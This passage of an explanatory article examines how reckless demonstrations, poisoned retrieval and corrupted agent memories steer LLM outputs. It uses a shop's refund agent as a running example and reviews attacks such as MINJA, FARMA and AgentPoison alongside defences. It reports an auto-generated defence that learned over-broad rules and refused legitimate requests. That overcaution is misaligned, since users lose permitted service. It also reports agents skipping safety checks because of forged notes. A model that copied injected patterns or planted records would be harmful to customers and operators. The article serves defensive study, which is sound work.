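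Some of the 64 questions touched on money, health or physical danger, where reckless advice might carry over directly. On the 35 with no such connection, the rates barely changed, at 28.6% against 1.1% and 31.4% against 1.4%. On another 35 questions, designed to bring out bad character traits, the gap grew to between 51 and 68 points.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models depend on the questions, the judge and the score thresholds. Changing the questions had a similarly large effect here. The gap between demonstrations and documents persisted through all these checks, so it is better supported than any particular rate.

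### An invitation to continue

Liu and colleagues then tested which aspect of a demonstration caused the effect. They presented one set of financial answers in several ways and collected 128 replies for each.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with an open slot for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
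| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| A log of the assistant's past replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once a label marked the answers as something other than behaviour to copy. When the team replaced the reckless documents with sensible ones of matching length, no replies were misaligned, with or without the request to continue. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied the format of the training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and found that format matters in fine-tuning too.

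All the text in these tests was in a single user message, which is also where a customer would paste a made-up record. On a susceptible model, the customer would not need to forge role markers, since a plain request to continue in the same way could be enough.

### Who appears to have written the answers

Next, Liu and colleagues put the reckless answers into a real conversation history, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the output of a tool. They used 105 replies for each figure below.

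| Model and subject | Assistant's replies | With request to continue | Tool output | With request to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the request almost equally often in both roles. xAI's Grok often continued its own apparent replies but almost never continued the tool's output. The difference on Grok is large, but the evidence for it is inconclusive. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Liu and colleagues obtained p-values of 0.094 and 0.063, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

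The rates in the table probably understate how susceptible Gemini was. A human rater judged all 11 sampled Gemini replies to these requests to be misaligned, but the model judge had flagged only two. Only one person did this check, so it isn't enough to calculate a corrected rate.

A developer who puts past cases into the prompt as assistant messages therefore takes a risk that depends on the model. Moving the cases into tool output might protect a system built on Grok but would do very little for one built on Gemini. If the move works, it also makes the model less likely to copy the honest cases, which the refund tool needs it to do.

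### Models that showed no effect

The null results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 come from a small screen, with 32 replies per condition compared with 640 in the main experiment. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and Grok's rate with financial demonstrations was 10.9% in a larger test. An effect as large as Gemini's is therefore very unlikely in these three models, but one nearly as large as Grok's can't be ruled out. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the judge, so it presumably graded its own replies.

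*Conditional misalignment* reports that misbehaviour in fine-tuned models that had seemed to disappear came back when the test questions included cues from the training context. Similarly, a model that resists one style of demonstration might respond to another.

Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples. Most refused to follow the reckless pattern or became incoherent. Gemini's response weakened in longer prompts. With financial examples, the rate was 40.6% for two examples, 39.7% for eight and 7.8% for 64, partly because refusals became more common. The power law for many-shot jailbreaking would predict the opposite. Liu and colleagues used only one collection of examples for this test, so the particular examples may have caused the decline. Even so, developers can't assume that short prompts are safe.

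### Retrieved documents

In a further test, closer to a working RAG system, Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of reckless and sensible documents. They retrieved eight documents for each of 24 questions per subject. Reckless documents made up 26% of the results for finance and 46% for sports. They then gave Gemini the same results either as evidence to consult or as a pattern to follow.

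On questions about the same subjects as the documents, 1.0% of finance replies and 2.6% of sports replies were unsafe when the documents served as evidence, compared with 18.8% and 54.5% when they served as a pattern to follow. The spread to unrelated questions was weaker. It was 4.5% for finance, which was not statistically significant after correction, and 50% for sports, where only 22 replies were coherent enough to score.

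Poisoned documents may still be harmful when the model treats them as evidence. These results come from a test of whether Gemini copied bad advice, whereas attacks such as PoisonedRAG plant false facts. A model that consults a document for facts may well repeat a false one.

### A system message as a defence

The last experiment tested whether the developer could override a user's invitation to continue a pattern of reckless answers. The user message contained the answers and either a direct request to continue the pattern (53.3% misaligned replies for finance and 49.5% for sports) or a reworded request with a false claim of authority (40.0% and 56.2%). A system message that marked the block of answers as untrusted evidence cut all four rates to zero, with no change to the user message. Each case had 105 replies, so the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

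To test whether Gemini could still use the block, Liu and colleagues had it find a code that appeared only there, while an attacker tried to make it report a false one. Gemini found the correct code in all 64 trials with the system message, compared with 15 of 64 under one attack without the message.

Liu and colleagues call the attack with the false claim of authority "adaptive", but they wrote it in advance and did not revise it to get past the system message. They also did not test attacks spread over several turns. They point out that the system message both labelled the text as untrusted and put that label in a message that Gemini gives priority over the user's. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, and it covered only Gemini.

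### Were the models just following instructions?

Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following could explain much of what they found. A model that obeys a request to imitate the text it is given will produce harmful replies only when that text is harmful. One of their experiments supports this explanation. When they replaced the examples with a description of a reckless financial persona, 68.8% of Gemini's replies were misaligned, compared with 41.4% when they used examples.

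They also looked for a cause inside a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20B. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied requests to continue harmful text, but changing it did not reliably change the model's behaviour, so they make no claim about the mechanism.

Instruction-following is a less natural explanation for the main result, because those demonstrations came with no request to continue. An open slot after eight answers is arguably an implied request, and the model does treat it somewhat like one. If a customer pastes in a fake record and explicitly asks the tool to carry on in the same way, a system message can outrank that instruction, but a customer who pastes in the record and adds only his claim has given no such instruction to outrank. Every attack in the system-message experiment included an explicit request, so it remains unclear how well the defence would work against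 examples alone.

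## Examples a system saves from its own past work

A made-up record that a customer pastes into a chat normally affects only that chat. Its effect can last much longer if the refund tool has a memory, which is a store of examples taken from its own completed cases. Suppose the shop turns the tool into an agent that checks orders, decides claims, issues payments and saves each case it handles well. Support staff no longer close these tickets, so the tool now writes the examples it will later copy.

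### How an outsider gets into memory

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memories, describes the loop with two operations:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t, the operation ρ searches the memory M for material relevant to the request x. After the session, the operation U updates M from τ, the full record of the session. This record includes the agent's actions and the text it read, such as the customer's message and tool results. Anyone who controls some of that text can influence what U saves. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker can't alter the memory software or the user's requests and changes only what a tool returns. The agent's own update at the end of the session can then store the change.

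In the shop, a customer might ask for a refund on a kettle he bought 45 days ago and no longer wants, claiming that someone on the phone had already agreed to it. The agent accepts the claim and issues the refund, and he gives it a good rating. The agent then saves his message, its own reasoning (late refunds are fine if staff have agreed) and the outcome as a successful example, even though the customer has no write access to the saved examples. When another customer makes a similar claim, the search returns this case as a demonstration, and the agent imitates it and saves a second record.

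### What a "success" label certifies

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes agents that save a case only if they judge the task successful. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as success. If the shop's test is that the payment went through and the customer was happy, every wrongly paid refund passes. The label records only that the refund met this test, but the agent later treats it as evidence that the decision was right.

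Labeling a single saved task as a success or a failure can greatly change how often an agent complies with a harmful request. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, gave agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro a memory of one earlier task and then sent them a harmful request of the same kind. Without any memory, the agents complied in 40.0% of trials. A remembered success raised this to 81.2%, and a remembered failure lowered it to 6.2%. With one success and one failure in memory, the rate was 41.2% or 43.8%, depending on which came first.

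Each figure comes from 80 trials split evenly between four set-ups, and the results varied by set-up. In one, the mixed memories raised the rate well above its starting level instead of cancelling out. In another, a remembered success raised compliance from 10% to 80% even though the agent had a prominent warning that the request came from an untrusted source. The study used only one model, but the main effect is too large to be chance. The results also suggest that an operator who saves only successes is discarding the records most likely to make the agent careful.

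### How one record becomes six

Suppose the search retrieves one bad record for ten later requests, and half the time the agent imitates it and saves the result as another success. The store then holds

1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6

bad records, although the attacker was responsible only for the first. The one-half is itself a product. It could mean, for instance, that the agent imitates the record 80% of the time and that 62.5% of the resulting decisions pass the success test.

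Each request adds at most one record, so another ten similar requests would bring the total to 11 if the rate stayed at one-half. The rate would probably rise, because six bad records can fill all four places in the prompt, whereas the original filled only one.

OWASP's entry on memory poisoning focuses mainly on this persistence, which makes cleanup much harder. If the shop deletes the dishonest customer's record, there are still five others that the agent wrote while serving people who may have been honest. These five records also look like independent decisions even though they all derive from one, as with the four late refunds after the courier strike.

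### What the attackers needed

Researchers have tested attacks on memory that assume very different levels of access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add a few records to the store and whose trigger phrase appears in the later request. It tested agents for driving, answering questions and handling medical records. The abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, but the introduction gives 82% for retrieving a poisoned record and 63% for the whole attack, and the 63% figure is the one to compare with other studies. The attack worked even though poisoned records made up less than 0.1% of the store, because the researchers designed the trigger to make those records and the request similar to each other and unlike everything else.

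Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, also assume write access, but they forge the agent's notes about its own reasoning. Their attack, FARMA, plants notes claiming that a safety check is already complete, so that the agent skips it. An agent that imported medical records skipped the check in all 50 trials, on each of three models. The attack succeeded in 52% of trials on an agent that answered questions and 48% on one that shopped online. The researchers attribute the gap to competing evidence, since those two agents could see relevant passages or product listings when they decided. The import agent had a simple choice and a false precedent that named the exact case. A refund decision looks more like the import task, unless the agent can also see the order date and the shop's rule.

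An ordinary user account can be enough to corrupt an agent's saved examples. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only asks the agent questions. These lead the agent to write misleading reasoning and save it. When another user later asks about a particular patient, the agent fetches a different patient's data. On agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the attacker got bad records into memory 98.2% of the time, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time.

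The attack also works on newer models. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran MINJA on three tasks with no defences in place. Its success rate was 63% to 91% on GPT-5.4-mini and 46% to 67% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Srivastava and He's MemoryGraft attack starts with a document that the agent reads during its work. The document plants records of unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check, labelled as past successes. Ten of the 110 records in the test store were poisoned, but they accounted for 23 of the 48 records that the agent retrieved for 12 ordinary requests. The experiment measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the agent took the shortcuts. Like MemoryTrap, the attack depends on running the attacker's code, and Srivastava and He assume that the agent runs code it finds in a document.

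Some agents condense many past cases into a skill, a general procedure for later use. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who chooses up to 15 genuine, verified successes for the agent to learn from and attaches notes about why each one succeeded, but can't change the records themselves. In the shop, the attacker might pick 15 correct refunds for late claims on faulty kettles, with notes that credit the success to paying promptly. The agent could then learn to refund late kettle claims without checking that the kettle is faulty.

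SkillPoison's six reported success rates range from 17.86% to 95.71%. The notes seem to be essential to the attack. On one language task, accuracy was 24% under the attack and 96% when Zhang and colleagues removed the notes. Selectively choosing true cases was not enough to make the attack work in that test, which is somewhat reassuring for systems that let outsiders supply cases but not notes.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What the memory then held | What the study measured |
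|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Write access to part of the store, and a trigger in the later request | Harmful actions paired with the trigger | Whole attack succeeded: 63% |
| FARMA | Write access, including the labels for source and trust | False notes that a check was complete | Agent made the attacker's choice after a safe one without the attack: 48–100% |
| MINJA | A user account on a system with one shared memory | Misleading reasoning by the agent itself | Agent reasoned about the wrong target: 76.8% |
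| MemoryGraft | A document the agent reads, and an agent that runs code in documents | Unsafe shortcuts marked as successes | Poisoned share of retrieved records: 47.9% |
| SkillPoison | Choice of up to 15 real successes, with notes | A skill without its proper limits | Failures caused by the skill: 18–96% |

### Empty memories and helpful storage rules

These studies often start from conditions that favor the attacker. MemoryDojo begins with an empty memory. Karamchandani and colleagues compared an agent whose memory held forged notes with one that had no memory, so they can't separate the effect of forgery from the effect of having notes. An agent with honest notes about past checks might also skip some of them. In the MemoryGraft experiment, the researchers wrote the requests, the 100 honest records and the ten bad ones.

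How much this matters depends on the request. An empty memory has no honest records to retrieve instead of a bad one, whereas a shop that has handled thousands of kettle claims may have enough close matches to keep the bad record out of the prompt. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to common requests. But even a large memory can lack records similar to an unusual claim, or to one for a product the shop began selling last week, and a dishonest customer can choose what to claim for.

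MINJA also assumes that all users share one memory and that user feedback decides what the agent saves. The second assumption in effect lets the attacker approve his own entries. It is plausible, since LangChain advises filtering live runs by user feedback. But if the shop saves only cases that a member of staff has checked, the 98.2% injection rate is weak evidence about its system.

### A defence that learned to refuse too much

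A system can also draw the wrong rule from an accurate record. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) reviews an agent's sessions, looks for attacks that succeeded, and writes security rules for the agent to follow. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) tested SED on an attack in which hidden instructions got an agent to add an outsider to a private chat channel. SED correctly recognised the harm, but it could respond with a rule against adding people in general, when the problem was that the request came from an untrusted source.

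In ten runs without this attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one successful attack, it completed 18 of 50 and refused at least one in every run. Its performance on unrelated tasks did not change, and the original attack failed in all 60 later attempts. In a second set of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests instead of 36%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it again left at least one request uncompleted in every run.

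A team that monitored only attack success rate would think the defence was perfect here. In the shop's case, the same thing would happen if a customer got one late refund with a false story and the agent then refused late refunds on faulty goods too. The attacker gains no refund from those refusals, but the disruption might be enough for a competitor or a vandal.

The process can't start unless the first attack works. It worked on Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the hidden instructions, so SED had nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang also found that SED sometimes mistook legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, for harmful ones. It could then write an excessive rule even without an attacker, though they did not measure how often this happens.

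They also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, and all failed. In one, they planted false reports of completed actions in tool results, but these didn't fool SED's judge in any of ten cases, apparently because it based its verdict on what the agent had done. The shop could apply the same principle to its success labels. An order record that shows a return within 30 days is much better evidence of a correct refund than the customer's satisfaction.

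### Deciding what to save

A system can check each entry before saving it to memory. Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL, which scores entries for signs of forgery. It cut the FARMA attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on medical imports, from 52% to 6% on questions, and from 48% to 0% on shopping. It rejected none of 326 legitimate entries.

These results probably overstate the protection. On the medical task, only one component made any difference, and it relies partly on a list of phrases taken from the team's own attack templates. That component gave no significant protection when the team tested an attacker who knew the patterns and reworded the notes. SENTINEL is therefore evidence that a filter can catch a known style of forgery, but not that it can catch forgery in general.

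Srivastava and He suggest that the agent should cryptographically sign the cases it completes, so that the system can ignore unsigned ones. They did not test this. Signing should stop an outsider from inserting finished records, but it wouldn't stop MINJA, because in that attack the agent writes the bad record itself and would presumably sign it.

For systems like SED, which save general rules, Noor and Jiang tested two checks on how broad a new rule is. The first gives the model that writes the rule a similar but legitimate case to compare with the attack. The second generates legitimate requests, tests whether the rule would block them, and narrows the rule if it does. On Nemotron, the first check raised success on legitimate requests from 52% to 82%, and the second raised it to 88%. On gpt-oss-120b, the first raised it from 44% to 72%, and the second to 60%, so neither is clearly better.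 Both kept the original attack's success rate at zero, but neither fully restored normal service, partly because the agent sometimes applied a properly limited rule too strictly.

A simpler rule would break the copying loop. If the agent never saves a case it decided by following a remembered one, ten retrievals of a bad record leave one bad record instead of six. The agent would learn less from its own work, but the shop might accept this and save only cases that staff decided independently.

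Giving each user a separate memory would stop MINJA from affecting other people's requests unless the attacker took over their accounts, a possibility that Dong and colleagues raise. Separate memories suit an assistant that remembers personal preferences. For refunds, they could make matters worse, because a dishonest customer's later claim would be compared only with his own past cases and not with those of honest customers. The shop would do better to keep its refund precedents in one shared memory that staff control, and use personal memories only for details such as a customer's preferred delivery address.

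Expiry dates may not remove an error that has already been copied. Suppose every record expires after 90 days, but a bad one has produced five copies by then. If each copy gets a new expiry date, the error outlasts the original. Each copy would have to inherit the expiry date of the record it imitated, so that all six expired together. Even then, expiry would also remove good records, and a rare one may be the only thing that keeps the system from following a bad record when it handles an unusual claim.

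### Repairing a memory after an attack

Deletion works only if someone can identify the bad records. Liu, Liang and their co-authors propose a gentler method called DREAM, which gives every record a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight during a search. DREAM periodically adds a little random noise to each record's vector and measures how the record responds. It treats a record as suspicious if its score is unusually low compared with the rest, which assumes that most of the memory is sound. The weight w of a suspicious record then shrinks:

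w′ = w × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × s) × (1 − c)

Here s is the level of suspicion, c reflects how useful the record has been, and λ₀ and k are settings. With λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10, the weight of a record under full suspicion with no history of usefulness falls from 1 to about 0.01 in one round. The record remains in the store but has almost no chance of reaching a prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on two sets of medical records and one of general questions. The table gives attack success rates without and with the repair.

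| Attack and model | Medical records, first set | Medical records, second set | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 0% | 60% → 0% |
| AgentPoison, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% → 3.7% | 37.5% → 0% | 80% → 3.5% |
| MINJA, GPT-5.4-mini | 90.7% → 1.6% | 63.4% → 0% | 90.8% → 12.0% |
| MINJA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% → 0% | 66.7% → 0% | 45.6% → 2.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary requests rose in every case, so the repair did not work by making the agents useless. But it isn't clear why DREAM works. It combines three measures of how a record responds to noise. On the first set of medical records, any one measure alone kept AgentPoison's success rate between 2% and 4%, but one pair let it rise to 77%. The third measure is calculated entirely from one of that pair, so leaving it out removed no information about the record. This result is odd enough that it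 needs independent replication before an organization relies on the method.

The formula also protects records that have been useful. If c is 0.9, the same fully suspicious record keeps about 64% of its weight after one round. That is appropriate when DREAM has flagged a legitimate record by mistake. But if the shop measures usefulness by customer satisfaction, every customer wrongly paid for a late claim could give a high score to the precedent for paying such claims.

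## Checking examples before they are used

A shop can try to keep bad tickets away from the model by checking them when they are saved or when a search returns them. When a ticket is saved, staff or software have time to compare it with the order records, but they can't know which later claims it will influence. When a search returns the ticket, software can compare it with the new claim and the other tickets, but the check must be quick because a customer is waiting, and it runs on every request.

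| Check | Signal | When it can run | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | How improbable a language model rates the words | Admission or retrieval | Fluent lies |
| Comparison with other examples | Whether an example stands out, or several are suspiciously alike | Mostly retrieval | One or two hostile examples, or several with varied wording |
| Comparison with the model's own answer | How unlikely the model rates the recorded outcome | Admission or retrieval | Lies that fit what the model already expects |
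| Influence | How the output changes without the example | Retrieval | Several forgeries that support each other |
| A second model as judge | The text, and any records the judge receives | Admission or retrieval | Lies that neither the text nor the records expose |
| Human review | The same, plus knowledge of the business | Mostly admission | Anything the reviewer has no time or records to question |

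Most of the published tests use documents that answer factual questions, so their results carry over to demonstrations only in part.

### Odd wording and dense wording

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model rates a text. For a text R of n words, its logarithm is

f(R) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

where each term is the probability of a word given the words before it. A string of meaningless tokens scores high and ordinary prose scores low.

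Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, found that the perplexity of a whole text was a poor test for poisoning. Against the PoisonedRAG attack, it missed 37% to 59% of poisoned texts across five datasets and wrongly flagged 30% to 70% of clean ones. Their system, RAGuard, splits each text in two. It flags the text if the halves differ sharply in perplexity, if either half scores very high, or if the text is unusually similar to the question. RAGuard also retrieves 15 texts instead of five, so that enough clean ones remain after filtering.

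The RAGuard defence missed 3% to 8% of the poisoned texts and flagged 2% to 10% of the clean ones. On the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-3.5 answered none of the targeted questions correctly without a defence and 99.9% of them correctly with RAGuard. When there was no attack, RAGuard flagged 2.3% to 6.3% of clean texts, while TrustRAG, another defence, discarded 20.5% to 47.2%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the similarity test. RAGuard takes its limits from the most extreme 2.5% of 1,000 randomly chosen texts. But the 15 closest matches among 2.7 million texts should nearly all be more similar to the question than 97.5% of a random sample, so the test should remove almost all of them. The real program presumably sets this limit differently. The paper's security proof has a similar gap. It uses the hostile share of the whole database to bound the hostile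 share of the retrieved texts, although similarity search can make the retrieved share much larger.

False texts can be fluent and still be recognisable by their vocabulary. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observed that PoisonedRAG's texts contain many words from both the question and the wrong answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small model answer the question from one retrieved text at a time. It then counts how often words related to the question or the model's answer occur in the text, and divides by the number of different words in the text. A text with 40 different words and ten such occurrences scores 0.25, above the default limit of 0.2, so FilterRAG discards it.

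With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several texts, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 94% to 8.2%. The system gave the attacker's answer 8.0% of the time even with no poisoned texts, so the filter removed nearly all of the effect. Accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 91.3% without an attack. The loss was larger on Natural Questions, where accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. ML-FilterRAG, a version that combines several measures, reached 81.1% there.

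The choice of limit affects both the attack's success rate and the system's accuracy. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, a limit of 0.1 held the attack's success rate to 5% but reduced accuracy to 62.4%, because the filter threw out many good texts. At 0.2 the figures were 9% and 84.0%, and at 0.5 they were 54% and 28.0%. A shop would have to choose its limit without knowing what the next attack looks like. Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, with two poisoned and two clean texts among the candidates each time.

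Word density also seems a poor way to detect forged demonstrations. A good precedent for a kettle claim is short, repeats the words of the claim, and ends in "refund" or "no refund", one of which has to be the answer. FilterRAG would measure the same dense overlap in an honest ticket as in a forged one.

### When agreement is suspicious

A check that compares examples with one another can flag the one that differs from the rest. This works when most of the examples are clean, but it fails when the attacker fills most of the prompt, because a clean example then stands out. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for texts that are too similar to one another. In 896 of the paper's 900 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to each other than to the clean ones.

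GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five, drops near-copies, and sorts the rest into groups of similar texts. It gives each group of three or more a score,

similarity to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness

and removes the group with the highest score. The method therefore tests the independence assumption more than the honesty one. It might well have caught the four late refunds that all came from one goodwill decision, even though every ticket was true.

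With five poisoned documents per question, GuardRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's average success across six models to 0.8% on Natural Questions, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS MARCO. It also removed 6%, 3% and 10% of the clean documents, respectively. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 77% to 87% of the time on Llama-2-13B, one of the six models, and 23% to 40% of the time on GPT-4o. A version of PoisonedRAG that tunes its wording to the search system still succeeded 16.2% of the time on average against GuardRAG on MS MARCO.

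GuardRAG removes more clean documents when they agree with each other. With no attack, it removed 11.4% of clean documents, and accuracy was 90%. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, it removed 35.6%, and accuracy fell to 72%. In one case under attack, the model was asked which county the town of Macungie is in. GuardRAG grouped five false passages with four true ones and deleted all nine, leaving the model with an advert for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training.

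The refund tool has no such knowledge to rely on. If the shop sells a batch of kettles with a leaking seal, dozens of customers will write nearly the same complaint. GuardRAG could then remove the honest precedents just when the tool needs them. A single forged ticket can't form a group of three, so the one-document attacks described earlier would be a much harder test for GuardRAG.

### Removing one example at a time

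A confusingly named second RAGuard, from July 2026, measures influence. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer once with all the retrieved texts and once more without each text in turn. Five texts therefore require six answers. Each text i gets the score

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the text, and ΔHᵢ is the fall in the model's uncertainty when the text is gone. The filter discards the text with the highest score.

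On Natural Questions with 10% of the data poisoned, the defence reduced attack success from 10.1% to zero. Only 69 questions counted towards the rate, so it stopped about seven successful attacks, and the true success rate with the defence could still be about 4%. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once, placed at most one poisoned text among those retrieved for a question, and did not test PoisonedRAG.

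The paper explains that the method should fail when two poisoned texts assert the same falsehood, because removing either one changes little and so neither looks influential. In the earlier vote among four tickets, an attacker with three forgeries wins 3 to 1, and still wins 2 to 1 if any one of them is removed, so the filter detects no change. Even if the filter deleted a forgery by chance, the false claim would still succeed.

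The system also assumes that queries are honest, so it does not cover the refund tool's main threat, a customer who writes both the old ticket and the new claim. It does not cover hidden triggers or attacks on questions of opinion either.

The opposite error, flagging a harmless text, is more troubling. Kumar and colleagues warn that the filter may do this because the text contains a "unique disambiguating fact", which can make it the most informative text in the prompt. M.S., Van and Wu (2024) deliberately look for examples like that in *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis*. They estimate how much each stored example affects a simple classifier and choose the most influential ones as demonstrations.

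M.S. and colleagues look for examples that reduce errors on a separate set of cases with known answers, so their score distinguishes helpful from harmful influence. Kumar and colleagues use no known answers, which makes their filter easier to deploy, but it can use only the size of the change and the model's confidence. Known answers would help the shop only if they covered the affected cases, since a forged ticket that affects only late kettle claims would look harmless on a test set of blender claims.

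### The island rule

A demonstration is useful when it teaches the model something the model would not have produced without it. A check that rejects demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability will therefore reject the most useful ones along with the false ones.

Suppose the shop's staff give customers on remote islands 60 days to return unwanted goods because the ferry is slow. This rule is unwritten, and no other shop has it. The model has already learned the ordinary 30-day rule from tickets that staff have checked. Before it sees any island cases, it puts the chance of a refund at 5% for any unwanted kettle returned after 45 days. The surprise of a recorded outcome y, in bits, is −log₂ P(y | x).

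| Ticket, 45 days after delivery | Recorded outcome | Model's probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland customer, genuine | No refund | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| Island customer, genuine | Refund | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| Mainland customer, forged | Refund | 5% | 4.3 bits |

A filter with a limit of 3 bits keeps the genuine mainland ticket, from which the model learns almost nothing, and rejects the other two. No limit can separate the island ticket from the forged one because their scores are equal. If the model instead assigned a 50% probability to every refund outcome, all three tickets would score 1 bit and the filter would keep them all, including the forged one.

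Measuring influence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a customer on an island files a claim, and the search returns tickets for one island refund and three mainland refusals. The model gives a 70% chance of "refund", because only the island ticket matches the customer's situation. Without that ticket, it gives a 95% chance of "no refund". If the similarity between the two answers is 0.4, the island ticket scores 0.6 for changing the answer. Removing it also lowers the model's uncertainty from 0.61 to 0.20 nats, which adds 0.2 to the score. Removing any of the refusals would neither change the answer nor make the model more certain, so those tickets score zero. The filter deletes the island ticket, and the customer doesn't get the refund she is due.

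The shop needs information from outside the model to tell the two surprising tickets apart. The order record shows the delivery address, and staff can confirm that the island rule exists. The shop can then add the confirmed rule to the checking model's prompt, so that a refund after 45 days is surprising only for mainland orders. This only works for exceptions that somebody has noticed and confirmed, but a surprising ticket is a good reason to ask staff whether an exception applies, even when it doesn't justify deleting the ticket.

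### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Machine-learning researchers have long studied training data with wrong labels. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) adapted several methods from that research to in-context learning. They randomly changed up to half the labels in an example store and assumed that the developer also had a trusted, correctly labelled set a tenth the size of the store. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that traditional defences may struggle with poisoned examples in a prompt.

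Some of their methods use a classifier trained on the trusted set, which gives a rough test of the island problem. One method discards any example whose label the classifier rates below 30%. On a task of spotting paraphrases, with the small model GPT-Neo and no wrong labels, this cut accuracy from 70.3% to 44.6% because the classifier was imperfect and the method discarded correctly labelled examples. Accuracy fell much less on the other two tasks, sentiment and hate speech, and when half the labels were wrong, the method improved accuracy on both.

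Another method replaces every label with the classifier's prediction. On a sentiment task with five labels, this reduced Llama2-7B's accuracy from 50.2% to 43.7% when all the original labels were correct. That is lower than the 45.4% the model scored without relabeling when half the labels were wrong.

Kang and colleagues had more success with a model that reads ten examples together and writes out corrected labels. With half the paraphrase labels flipped, its corrections raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 51.5% to 76.2%. On a two-label task, a label that is equally likely to be right or wrong carries no information, so the improvement must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the trusted examples used to train the correcting model. A shop that wants a similar result needs a similar set of checked tickets that includes the islanders.

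Random errors are easier to handle because they rarely gather in one place. If 10% of the shop's 10,000 tickets had wrong outcomes at random, the chance of at least three wrong ones in a prompt of four would be

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.4%

That store holds 1,000 wrong tickets, but an attacker can fill the whole prompt with five well-placed forgeries. The attacker can also keep rewording a ticket until it passes the check, whereas random errors don't change in response to it.

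### A second model or a person

A second model could read each ticket and judge whether it looks genuine. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell poisoned passages from genuine ones by their text alone. On Natural Questions, about 85% of the passages it flagged were poisoned, but it found only 22% to 23% of the poisoned ones. The test used equal numbers of each kind, so it must have wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine passages. In a store with five hostile tickets among 10,000, a classifier with the same rates would catch about one hostile ticket and flag about 400 genuine ones.

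A large language model would probably judge better than that classifier, though there appears to be no published test of how well one detects poisoned demonstrations. Given only the ticket, it has the same trouble with the island rule as any other model. It would be more useful if it were also given the order record and asked a narrow question. Asking whether the dates in the message match those in the record, for example, would expose the misleading toaster ticket.

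Human reviewers also seem untested on this task. They would catch few altered demonstrations by looking for odd wording, since most of advICL's read naturally to human annotators. But someone who knows the shop can recognise the island rule, which none of the automatic checks can do.

Review time depends on which tickets reach the reviewer. At a minute each, 10,000 tickets would take 167 hours. If the store holds 200 genuine island refunds and 20 forgeries, and software refers only the surprising tickets, the reviewer can read all 220 in less than four hours. Deleting them automatically would have removed ten genuine exceptions for every forgery. The reviewer still relies on the records, so an agent who had falsified both the record and the outcome would probably get the ticket through.

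### Attackers who know the check

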